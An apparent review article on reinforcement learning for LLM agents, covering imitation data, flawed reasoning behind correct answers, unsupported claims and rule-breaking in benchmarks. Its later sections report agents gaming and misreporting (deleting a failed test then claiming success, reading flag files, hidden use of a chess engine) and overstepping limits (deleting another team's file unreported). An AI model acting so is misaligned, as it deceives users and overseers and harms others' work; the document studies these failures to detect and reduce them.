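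Overconfidence is a particular problem for GRPO, which learns only from differences between rollouts of the same task. Suppose an agent has two ways to begin a task, and the one it uses less often works better. If it uses the better one 20% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 97% chance of including it at least once. If imitation has cut that rate to 1%, the chance falls to 15%, and GRPO can't learn from the other 85% of groups that the better method works.

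Too little imitation can be just as harmful. In experiments on compositional reasoning, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning generalised poorly when the model had received little fine-tuning beforehand. Results improved sharply after about 2,000 steps of fine-tuning and peaked at about 3,000. The model also remained trainable when it fitted its examples very closely, which conflicts with the plasticity account. How much imitation is too much probably depends on the task and how varied the examples are.

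NVIDIA provides little evidence on this question because it based its recipe on earlier studies and the team's experience rather than a comparison of different trajectory shares. The researchers did run 20 steps of GRPO on two fine-tuned models, one with mid-training and one without. On SWE-bench Verified, the model with mid-training went from 63.2 to 63.0, and the model without it went from 61.2 to 60.4. The mid-trained model kept its lead, but reinforcement learning improved neither model in so short a run.

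Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *MidTool*. They mid-trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on 20.3 billion tokens about general tool use, of which 9% were full agent trajectories, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On BFCL, reinforcement learning lowered the larger model's score from 47.6 to 45.8 without mid-training, but raised it from 51.1 to 55.1 with it. Across three benchmarks and two model sizes, reinforcement learning added more after mid-training in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the larger model on τ²-bench, which gained 7.2 points without mid-training and 6.6 with it. Training on trajectories first therefore does not seem to limit later gains from reinforcement learning, at least when the trajectories are a modest share of a broad mixture.

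*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on a model with just under 2 billion parameters, describes training on a much larger share of agent trajectories. They made up about 60% of the data in the model's last mid-training stage, which used 340 billion tokens. With the same later training, the model solved 17.7% of SWE-bench Verified with this stage and 12.4% without it. Its τ²-bench score rose from 12.5 to 15.0, while its BFCL score fell from 59.3 to 58.0. A large share can therefore help a small model, but comparing results with and without the stage doesn't show whether 60% is better than 10%, or how much reinforcement learning contributed in either case.

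The Tencent team also worried that imitation would narrow the model's range of actions too early, so it made the examples more varied. In successful coding trajectories, the team generated an alternative action at each point where the agent edited or tested code. It cut failed trajectories at the first such point and added one alternative there, which kept the useful beginning and discarded most of what followed.

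### Trajectories on their own

Trajectories seem to work badly on their own, which is another reason to limit their share. Jiang and colleagues varied the mid-training data for their smaller model and kept the fine-tuning fixed. The data included full trajectories and exercises that a model had written from web pages, manuals and code. One kind of exercise was to find the right arguments for a tool in its documentation. MCP-Universe tests agents on real tool servers.

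| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Documents and code | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Documents and code, plus full trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Documents and code, plus exercises from documents | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Everything | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Adding only full trajectories made the model much better at writing correct function calls but roughly halved its scores on the two more interactive benchmarks. Only the complete mixture improved scores on all three benchmarks. It was also the largest mixture, which may explain some of its lead, but size can't explain why adding trajectories to the documents lowered two of the scores. With the complete mixture, the model still scored zero on MCP-Universe's web-search tasks, so general tool practice did not produce a search agent.

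*ZGCM-1* reports a similar problem in fine-tuning. Training on agent data alone made the model worse at interacting with its environment, which the developers attribute to the loss of general skills such as following instructions precisely. Mixing general and agent data throughout worked better than training on general data first and agent data afterwards. The report gives no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the effects is unclear. Agent trajectories made up only 3.5% of the examples in the final fine-tuning set.

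### What else the student copies

The fine-tuning loss treats all of the agent's tokens alike. If a teacher wrote "the tests pass" without running any tests, the student learns to write that sentence just as it learns to make a correct tool call. It also picks up habits from the teacher's chain of thought, even if its own developers never reward them.

*ZGCM-1* screened a large pool of software trajectories for false claims of this kind. There was no environment in which to run the code, so any statement that a new test had passed was unsupported. The filter rejected trajectories that contained such a statement and gave lower scores to those with other unsupported claims of success. This rule and several others together removed 3,554 of 280,852 candidates, or about 1.3%. Such claims are relatively easy to catch because nothing in these trajectories could have supported them, whereas checking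 what an agent wrote about a web page requires comparing the claim with the page.

Some methods of making trajectories can themselves introduce unsupported steps. For part of its research data, *Youtu-LLM* started with finished academic papers and legal decisions, then had a model write searches that would lead to the sources those documents cite. The final text is reliable and the search results are real. But because the method works backward from the sources, a query may contain a detail that nothing earlier in the trajectory would have suggested, as with the hidden guides in *Davinci-Tool*.

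A capable teacher can also skip a step that the student needs. If it learned the shop's 30-day rule in its own training, it might look up the order and answer correctly without opening the returns policy. A filter that checks only the answer would keep this trajectory. A smaller student that hasn't learned the rule would then learn to answer just as confidently without opening the returns policy, and reinforcement learning would start from a model that already skips this step.

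## Correct answers from reasoning that is wrong or unused

A rollout can earn full reward even when its written reasoning is wrong or unused. The reasoning may contain an error that doesn't change the answer. In the returns example, an agent that miscounts 17 days as 27 still answers "yes", since 27 is also inside the 30-day window. The reasoning may also be correct but have no effect on the answer. Another agent's answer might be fixed at "yes" before it writes out a correct count of the days. Both agents earn the same reward as rollout A. A careful reader can catch the miscount, but nothing in the second agent's text shows that the count didn't affect its answer.

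### Flawed arguments that reach the right answer

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged a solution sound only if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. On the 146 problems that asked for a definite answer, the models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions were sound.

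| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound solutions | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training set | 56 | 52 | 30 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 49.6% |

The paper's text once gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions in the third group, but according to the counts, that is the share of sound solutions. Most of the flawed solutions contained a logical fallacy, and about a third relied on guessing, such as checking a few cases and assuming the pattern continues.

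Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they did not examine the same models before reinforcement learning, so they can't tell whether the outcome reward caused the flaws. They also grade strictly, failing a solution for a single gap. Still, a verifier that checked only answers would have rewarded 59 unsound solutions along with the 58 sound ones.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reported a very different result on the easier mathematics problems of MATH-500, where every model tested very rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning or a wrong answer with valid reasoning. The researchers also gave models pairs of responses to the same request and asked them to write a critique and then choose the better response. They compared each critique with one written by a human. The critique was flawed in 26.10% of Gemini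 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge model. In one example, a judge model correctly preferred an essay on the French Revolution, but it did so for the essay's structure and called both essays accurate, whereas the human critic had faulted the other essay for historical errors.

These percentages may be somewhat high, because a valid criticism can count as a flaw if the human didn't make it. They also cover only the critiques, not the rest of the models' reasoning.

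Wang and colleagues explain the contrast by the number of possible answers. A judge that picks randomly between two responses is right half the time, whereas a mathematics answer can be almost any number or expression. This can't be the whole explanation, since olympiad answers are also numbers and expressions. A more general explanation is that the mismatch depends on how easily wrong reasoning can reach the right answer, and having few options is only one thing that makes this easy. If a problem asks for the largest number with some property, trying small cases may reveal the answer long before the solver can prove it. In a routine exercise, most of the argument is calculation, so a mistake usually changes the answer.

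Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, provide a cleaner comparison, because the same model answered both whole-number math problems (AIME, with answers from 0 to 999) and multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They read 20 correct responses from each of three benchmarks and found unreliable reasoning in 4 for AIME 2024, 1 for AIME 2025 and 10 for GPQA-Diamond. The samples are small, but a model judge found similar rates on the full sets: 15.5%, 10.9% and 45.7%, respectively.

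### The case that outcome reward favours sound reasoning

None of this means that training on outcomes makes reasoning worse. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it should make reasoning better, because sound reasoning succeeds more often. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound one, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. With the usual reward of 1 or 0, the mean reward in a large group of rollouts is

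μ = pα + (1 − p)β

With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average group-relative advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound reasoning more likely on average.

Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability 0.9 and unsound reasoning with probability 0.3, and the model produces 50 rollouts of each kind for one task. Sixty of the 100 answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49.

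| Reasoning | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 45 | +0.82 |
| Sound | Wrong | 5 | −1.22 |
| Unsound | Right | 15 | +0.82 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 35 | −1.22 |

The average advantage is +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for unsound reasoning, as the formulas predict. But each of the 15 lucky rollouts gets +0.82, the same as a sound rollout that succeeds, and they make up a quarter of the rollouts the update reinforces. If training later raised the share of sound reasoning to 90%, lucky rollouts would fall to 3 of every 84 right answers, but each would still have an advantage of about +0.44.

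The argument is weaker than it looks because it treats all unsound reasoning as one kind. Suppose 10 of the 50 unsound rollouts use a shortcut that always works on this task, while the other 40 succeed only 5 times. The overall success rate for unsound reasoning is still 0.3, so the theorem's condition holds. But the shortcut's average advantage is +0.82, compared with +0.61 for sound reasoning, so training will favour the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related exception, in which a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers and training reinforces it. Another exception is the always-"yes" policy in the returns example, which did as well as imperfect checking.

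Wen and colleagues address a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. When K is large, a base model often matches or beats its trained version, and some researchers have concluded that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues argue that many of the base model's successes are lucky. On AIME, even picking whole numbers at random would give about a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts. They therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its answer was right and a judge model accepted its reasoning. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed well ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on a third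 that contained many physics problems.

They also repeated the training run and tracked the model's reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, which supports their argument. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. Once every rollout for a question is right, all the advantages are zero, so an outcome reward can't correct the remaining flaws.

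### Penalising flawed positives

Ding and colleagues found less improvement in a smaller model. They define a flawed positive as a rollout with a right answer and at least one logically invalid step. Using a judge model, they found that flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts from three models before training. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%. This may conflict with the results of Wen and colleagues, although the two groups used different models and judges.

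The obvious remedy is to treat a flawed positive as a failure. In a trial, this produced a better final model but slowed the early gains, when the model could rarely produce a fully sound solution and flawed successes were the best examples it had. FAPO is meant to keep the early benefit of flawed positives. It assigns a reward of +1 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 to a flawed positive and −1 to a wrong answer. As the model improves, the advantage of a flawed positive changes from positive to negative on its own. Two groups of eight rollouts, one from early in training and one from later, illustrate this change.

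| Stage | Sound and right | Flawed but right | Wrong | Mean reward | Effect on flawed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.25 | Reinforced, since 0 is above the mean |
| Later | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.25 | Discouraged, since 0 is below the mean |

If the reward for a flawed positive is 1 − λ, the switch comes when the ratio of sound to wrong rollouts exceeds 2/λ − 1. With the default λ = 1, this happens when sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones.

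To find flawed reasoning, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge model to locate the first error in a solution. Using it added less than 20% to the training time. With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, where this share was highest, it fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%, possibly in part because the training problems were all mathematics.

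The default timing may also be too lenient. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter model, switching when sound rollouts reached half the number of wrong ones scored 39.6, compared with 36.8 for the default and 32.1 for no penalty. When the researchers tried a different reward, which gave credit for the proportion of steps before the first error, the model learned to leave out steps it was unsure of, and progress stalled.

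For judge models, Wang and colleagues used a bonus instead of a penalty. A correct verdict earned extra reward if the critique agreed with a human's main points, and a wrong verdict earned nothing however good its critique. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained a second model to predict this bonus for examples without one. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores average 63.4%.)

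### Reasoning that the model does not use

A judge that reads the chain of thought can't tell whether the answer depended on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, test this by interrupting the model. They keep only the first k tokens of its reasoning, force it to answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives the answer it eventually gave. With T tokens in the full reasoning, the Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

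CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability pₖ of "yes" and the other with probability p_T. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 when the distributions are the same to about 0.69 when they are completely different. If the final probability is 0.95, an interrupted probability of 0.90 adds about 0.005 to the average, and one of 0.50 adds about 0.14. A CIR near zero means that cutting the reasoning short hardly changes the answer. Usually this is because the answer was settled before the reasoning began, but a model that reaches the answer in its first few lines and uses the rest to check it would also have a low CIR.

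The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), is about whether the text is clear enough to lead a reader to an answer. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A separate model then works out the answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning together and once from the reasoning alone:

SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they differ

For the returns question, "delivered 3 November, 30-day window, 17 days gone" would probably pass, while "I will check the policy and decide" would not. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, because a model can rely heavily on a bad argument and a clear argument can lead to a wrong answer.

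Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or counting letters, and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On one task, the model got better at transforming grids of numbers while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A Llama model of similar size ended up solving a number puzzle with a chain of thought that consisted only of "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

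To test whether the reasoning had helped, the researchers trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where the reasoning had gone unused, with both measures ending below 0.15, direct answering did better by an average of 5.3 percentage points, so the reasoning was unnecessary there. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did better by 18 points.

The argument by Wen and colleagues fails when the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning. A sound chain of thought is then no more likely than an unsound one to come with the right answer, so α equals β and the average advantage of each is zero. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) makes a similar point about the end of training. If only the answer is rewarded, every path to the right answer is equally good, including picking an answer and inventing a justification afterwards.

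On harder tasks, training on outcomes can improve both CIR and SR. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Presumably the model could not do these tasks without working through them, so the outcome reward favoured useful reasoning.

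### A few examples first, or an added reward

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight puzzles on which both measures had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write out its reasoning as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the smaller model on this reasoning, without the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The approximate values at the end were:

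| Examples used for fine-tuning | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a difference, which suggests that the model could use its reasoning but rarely started in a way that reinforcement learning could build on. Accuracy also rose from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets.

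The second remedy needs no expert examples. The researchers added either SR or CIR to the outcome reward:

reward = outcome score + weight × SR (or CIR)

In Xu's terms, the added reward breaks the tie between paths that reach the same answer, and even a small one can change behaviour abruptly. In the experiments, rewarding one measure generally raised the other too. The reasoning became more useful to a reader, but final accuracy on the puzzles stayed about the same, as one would expect when the added reward is for something the final check never measured.

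A model might earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers tested a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. The gains remained, which rules out copying as their source, but rewarding the text of a chain of thought carries other risks.

The weight also needs to be chosen carefully. The researchers recommend a weight of 1, and the outcome score is at most 1, so a wrong answer with clear reasoning can score as high as a right answer with vague reasoning. Accuracy did not fall in these experiments, but when Wang and colleagues gave their critique bonus even for wrong verdicts, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8% and critique quality stopped improving late in training.

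## Completed tasks with unsupported claims or broken rules

Besides an agent's written reasoning, its trajectory includes a record of what it looked up and changed. Researchers can use this record to check whether the agent had seen evidence for its answer and whether it followed its instructions.

### The same answer in two hidden worlds

To separate guessing from knowing, Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave a model tasks that lacked one necessary fact, along with a tool that would reveal it in a single call. Each task shows a table of five candidates and asks whether exactly one qualifies. In one version, a candidate qualifies only if every field in the row is YES. For example, Ana's row might be all YES, three other rows might each contain a NO, and Ben's row might be all YES except for one field that reads "not supplied". The prompt explains that "not supplied" means unknown,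 not false. It also forbids assumptions and gives the exact location of the missing value.

Ben's missing value could be NO or YES. If it is NO, Ana is the only candidate who qualifies, and "Ana" is the right answer. If it is YES, two candidates qualify, and the right answer is that no single candidate is established. A model that answers "Ana" without looking up the value has the same information in both cases, so it can be right only by luck.

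A separate program detects such answers without knowing the hidden value. It tries each possible value of the missing field and works out the correct answer for each. If those answers differ, the model needed the evidence, so naming a candidate without it was unsupported.

In one experiment, Qwen3-32B attempted 64 tasks of this kind. Whenever the program detected an unsupported answer, it requested the missing value and let the model answer again.

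| First answer | Number | After the evidence arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | (no request needed) |
| Unsupported, right by accident | 11 | All 11 kept, now with support |
| Unsupported, wrong | 10 | All 10 corrected |

An outcome reward would have credited 54 of the first answers, but 11 of those, about one in five, were guesses. Gathering the extra evidence took 21 tool calls and turned no right answer into a wrong one. The model also kept its answers on 32 control tasks that already contained enough information. But Bronder had deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of them, so these tasks don't show how often the program would interrupt needlessly in ordinary use.

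In a larger experiment, Bronder tested whether a second chance to answer was enough to make the model reconsider, whatever the tool returned. Qwen gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 attempts. Bronder resumed each of these 33 conversations from the same point with three alternative tool responses, which differed by a single character. Qwen withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the response contradicted it, and kept it in all 33 when the response supported it or gave no information. The model could use the evidence when it was given, but had not requested it. In one case, Qwen noted in its reasoning that the missing field might let a second candidate qualify, then ruled that candidate out because it couldn't confirm a YES.

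The tasks are artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how common unsupported answers are elsewhere. Qwen's rate of unsupported answers was about 33% in the first experiment and 6% in the second, while a version of Google's Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 attempts and never gave an unsupported answer.

Qwen was also inconsistent on individual prompts. It attempted each one twice, and 29 of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer did so only once. GRPO learns from this kind of variation. If the reward depends only on the answer, an attempt that guesses "Ana" earns as much as one that checks in the world where "Ana" is right, but nothing in the other world. A training pool with equal numbers of both worlds should therefore teach the model to check, even with that reward. The returns tasks are far from that balance, since nine in ten orders were still returnable.

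### Web agents that skip the evidence or go beyond it

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people write down what an agent would need to see, because no program can try every possible value of a missing fact on a real website. Their 220 benchmark tasks use live English and Korean websites and are for agents that operate a browser through its screen. For example, an agent that recommends compact furniture for occasional guests needs evidence that the item can serve as a bed, fits a small room and has suitable dimensions. The agent can choose any product and take any route through the site, provided it sees this information on the way.

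Each attempt then gets three scores of 1 or 0:

- s = 1 if the answer appears to complete the task
- e = 1 if the agent saw the required evidence
- g = 1 if what the agent saw supports the main claims in its answer

The benchmark averages these over all tasks in three ways:

task success rate = mean of s

evidence success rate = mean of s × e

grounded success rate = mean of s × e × g

The strongest agent completed 183 tasks (83.2%), but only 107 (48.6%) still counted as successes after the checks on evidence. The other 76, about two in five of its apparent successes, were hidden failures.

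The difference between the first two rates measures how often an agent completes a task without seeing the required evidence. Rollout B, which answered the returns question without looking anything up, is one such failure. In one example from *EVIDENT*, a user asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition tied to stress and emotional exhaustion. It had only reached a list of search results on topics such as diabetes burnout and parental burnout, and the statement never appeared on screen. The agent apparently drew it from its training.

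The difference between the last two rates measures how often an agent sees the required evidence but claims more than the evidence supports. A shop's assistant might read both the order record and the returns policy, correctly answer "yes", and add that the shop will pay the postage, which neither page mentions. Counting lookups would not catch this error, because the assistant made all the right ones.

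An answer counted as a hidden failure can still be true. WebMD may well describe burnout as the agent said. Nam and colleagues defend the strict standard by arguing that their tasks ask for things like current prices, availability and the look of a product, which a model can't confirm from memory. This is reasonable for a price but less so for a fact that hasn't changed in years. The task-completion score is also a judgement that the answer looks successful, so the gap doesn't show how many of the 76 answers were wrong.

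The judge, also a model, extracts the visible evidence from the agent's screenshots, matches it to the claims and requirements, and decides whether it supports them. On 126 trajectories, the judge agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether the agent had completed the task, and most disagreements concerned evidence in visual tasks, so the 48.6% is less certain than the 83.2%. In one disagreement, a product photo supported the agent's answer but the judge failed to extract the relevant detail, so some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes.

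### Customer service by the rules

Agents that change records can also do damage that a check of the final record misses. τ-bench checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information, but an agent can pass both checks and still tell the customer something false about the shop's rules.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reviews whole conversations from τ-bench's retail and airline sections. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four consistency checks, shown here with examples from the returns desk.

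| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | Accepting a return after 45 days |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the rules with the rules themselves | Telling the customer that the window is 14 days |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did with its tool calls | Reporting a refund that it never issued |
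| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent reported with what the tools returned | Giving the wrong delivery date |

Two more checks cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. A success that fails any of the six checks counts as a "corrupt success". For the three agents in the study, 27% to 78% of successes were corrupt.

The researchers ran each task four times, which also let them measure reliability as the share of tasks that an agent completed on all four attempts. These are the scores before the extra checks:

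| Agent | Retail, average success | Retail, four out of four | Airline, average success | Airline, four out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 31% | 48% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 46% | 40% | 18% |

When only successes without violations counted, the four-out-of-four rates fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed. Part of this fall occurs because one violation in four attempts is enough to disqualify a task. If 27% of successes included a violation and the violations were spread at random, only 0.73⁴, or about 28%, of the tasks that an agent had completed four times would remain. A shop may still care about the four-out-of-four rate, since it needs its assistant to follow the rules every time, but the share of successes that include a violation is a better guide to how often an agent breaks them.

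That share depends heavily on the judge, which was GPT-5. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, so it may misread the same rule in both roles. Because a single failed check disqualifies a success, false alarms could also inflate the share. If each of the six checks wrongly failed 5% of clean conversations, independently of the others, about 26% of clean successes would look corrupt. That is near the bottom of the reported range but far from the top.

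Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 of the corrupt successes by hand and found that each agent had a different pattern of violations. 78% of Kimi's were in policy faithfulness and policy compliance, Mistral mostly misreported data or policy, and GPT-5's errors were spread more widely. Random judging errors would be unlikely to produce such patterns, so much of the effect is probably real. Still, three agents on one benchmark are a small sample, and under the all-or-nothing rule a slightly wrong description of a policy counts the same as an unauthorised refund.

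The hand analysis also found faults in τ-bench. Some task definitions omit legitimate solutions, and some reward signals contradict each other. GPT-4.1 simulates the customers, and its behaviour sometimes leads to an accidental success. Some of the original scores are therefore wrong, and using them as training rewards would reinforce these accidental successes along with the agents' violations.

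### Outright cheating

An agent may also make a claim that it knows is doubtful. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent was asked to update a set of tests. It deleted a test that it had failed to convert, acknowledged the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted the tests.

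The agent had seen evidence against its own report, so this is more than a missing check. It is also close to cheating, a narrower category than reward hacking. In agent evaluations, cheating usually means taking an action the task did not permit, such as editing the tests or searching for a published solution.

Cheating and unsupported answers can occur separately. An agent that guesses lacks evidence for its answer but may break no other rule. An agent that finds the answer key has excellent evidence, so it would pass a check that its answer is supported, even though it got that evidence by cheating. Rewarding agents for using evidence, as some developers of search agents now do, therefore doesn't by itself discourage cheating.

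Training on outcomes also affects the two faults differently. A guess earns reward only when it happens to be right, so a balanced set of tasks can make guessing a poor strategy. Varying the answers doesn't discourage a cheat that the verifier doesn't detect, because it earns full reward every time, whatever the right answer is. Developers such as Reflection therefore search their task pools for exploits and remove them.

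The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, though it would have passed a check of the free space.

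The rates for nine of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

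The four open-weight models in the test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but no plausible error could explain the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Models from the same company also differ widely, so the rate probably depends a good deal on how developers train each model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

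Cheating can account for much of an agent's benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited every trajectory from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. When agents were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so 26.1% of attempts were genuine solutions. Agents looked up published solutions and read flag files directly from the evaluation infrastructure. Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute for an audit. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on similar tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it.

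Forbidding cheating helps, but how much depends on the case. In the cybersecurity study, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a prompt against it.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a much smaller experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available on the same computer. The model used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final output. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. Some of what a test counts as cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a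 vague rule. The vague rule doesn't excuse the model's failure to mention the engine, which could mislead a user into thinking it had won unaided.

How often agents cheat also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Even agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, so a low rate for an agent working alone may not hold when it can see others' submissions.

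## Two arguments for rewarding an agent's steps

A developer might reward an agent's steps for two reasons. Step rewards could help the agent learn the same task from fewer attempts. They could also train the agent to do things that the final result doesn't record, such as basing an answer on evidence or following the rules when issuing a refund. The two aims need different step rewards, and a reward that helps with one can hinder the other.

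### What one score per attempt costs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the training data meet a condition, scoring every step speeds up an agent's learning less than one might expect, given that an agent taking 64 steps would receive 64 scores instead of one.

In this setting, an earlier policy has produced a fixed set of n trajectories, each H steps long. Every step has a reward, but the data include only each trajectory's total, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner picks the one of N candidate reward functions whose summed step rewards have the smallest squared error against the recorded totals. It can then train on these fitted rewards as if someone had scored each step by hand.

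Let J(π) be the average total that a policy π would really earn, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × log(N/δ) ÷ n)

The sign ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". C(π) measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, across all actions in all states, of how often π takes an action to how often the data contain it. If π takes some action ten times as often as the old policy did, C(π) is at least 10.

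For a given accuracy, the number of trajectories n has to grow with H³, where H is the length of the task, so doubling the length multiplies n by about eight. This growth is polynomial. If it were exponential, every added step would multiply n by a fixed factor, and long tasks would soon need too many trajectories to be practical.

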